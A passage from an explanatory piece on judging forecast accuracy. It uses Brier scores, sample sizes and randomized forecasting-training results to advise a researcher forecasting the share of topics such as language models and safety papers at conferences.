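Forecasts about the future avoid most of these problems, since nobody knows the outcome yet. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the scores for the naive forecast of 68% and the corrected forecast of 50% from the worked example, along with a more confident forecast of 90%.

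| Forecast | Score if the share passes 10% | Score if it does not | Average if such events happen half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 68% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

If the share passes 10%, the naive forecast will score better than the corrected one, and the 90% forecast will score best. That result would be very weak evidence about which method is better. If such events really happen half the time, the corrected method scores only 0.03 better on average, while the difference on a single question varies by much more. She would need about 120 independent questions before the advantage was likely to stand out clearly from luck.

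She could write questions about the shares of other topics at the same ten conferences and score many of them as soon as the next proceedings appear. But 120 topics would give her fewer than 120 independent results, because when language models take up more of a conference, many other topics lose share together. She should spread the questions over several disciplines and years, and for each question also record a forecast based on the base rate alone. If the forecasts that use her case studies aren't more accurate than these simpler ones, she can stop spending time on the case studies.

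The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from four years of tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that forecasters given less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6–11% better than those given none. The researchers assigned the training at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect who volunteered for it. In the table, replacing 68% with 50% lowers the average score by 11%, which is about the same size of gain.

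The training taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, but also to average different estimates, update their forecasts and review their mistakes, so the experiment measured the combined effect of these techniques. Chang and colleagues also examined the reasons participants gave for their forecasts and found that participants who mentioned comparison classes tended to be more accurate. This is weaker evidence, because better forecasters may simply be more likely to think of comparison classes.

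The tournaments asked about elections, conflicts and economies, and most questions had an answer within about a year. Nobody has shown that the same training improves ten-year forecasts about research fields. A forecaster who waits until 2036 for her first score will also get it too late to correct her method, so she should also forecast each year's share of safety papers, starting with the 2026 proceedings.
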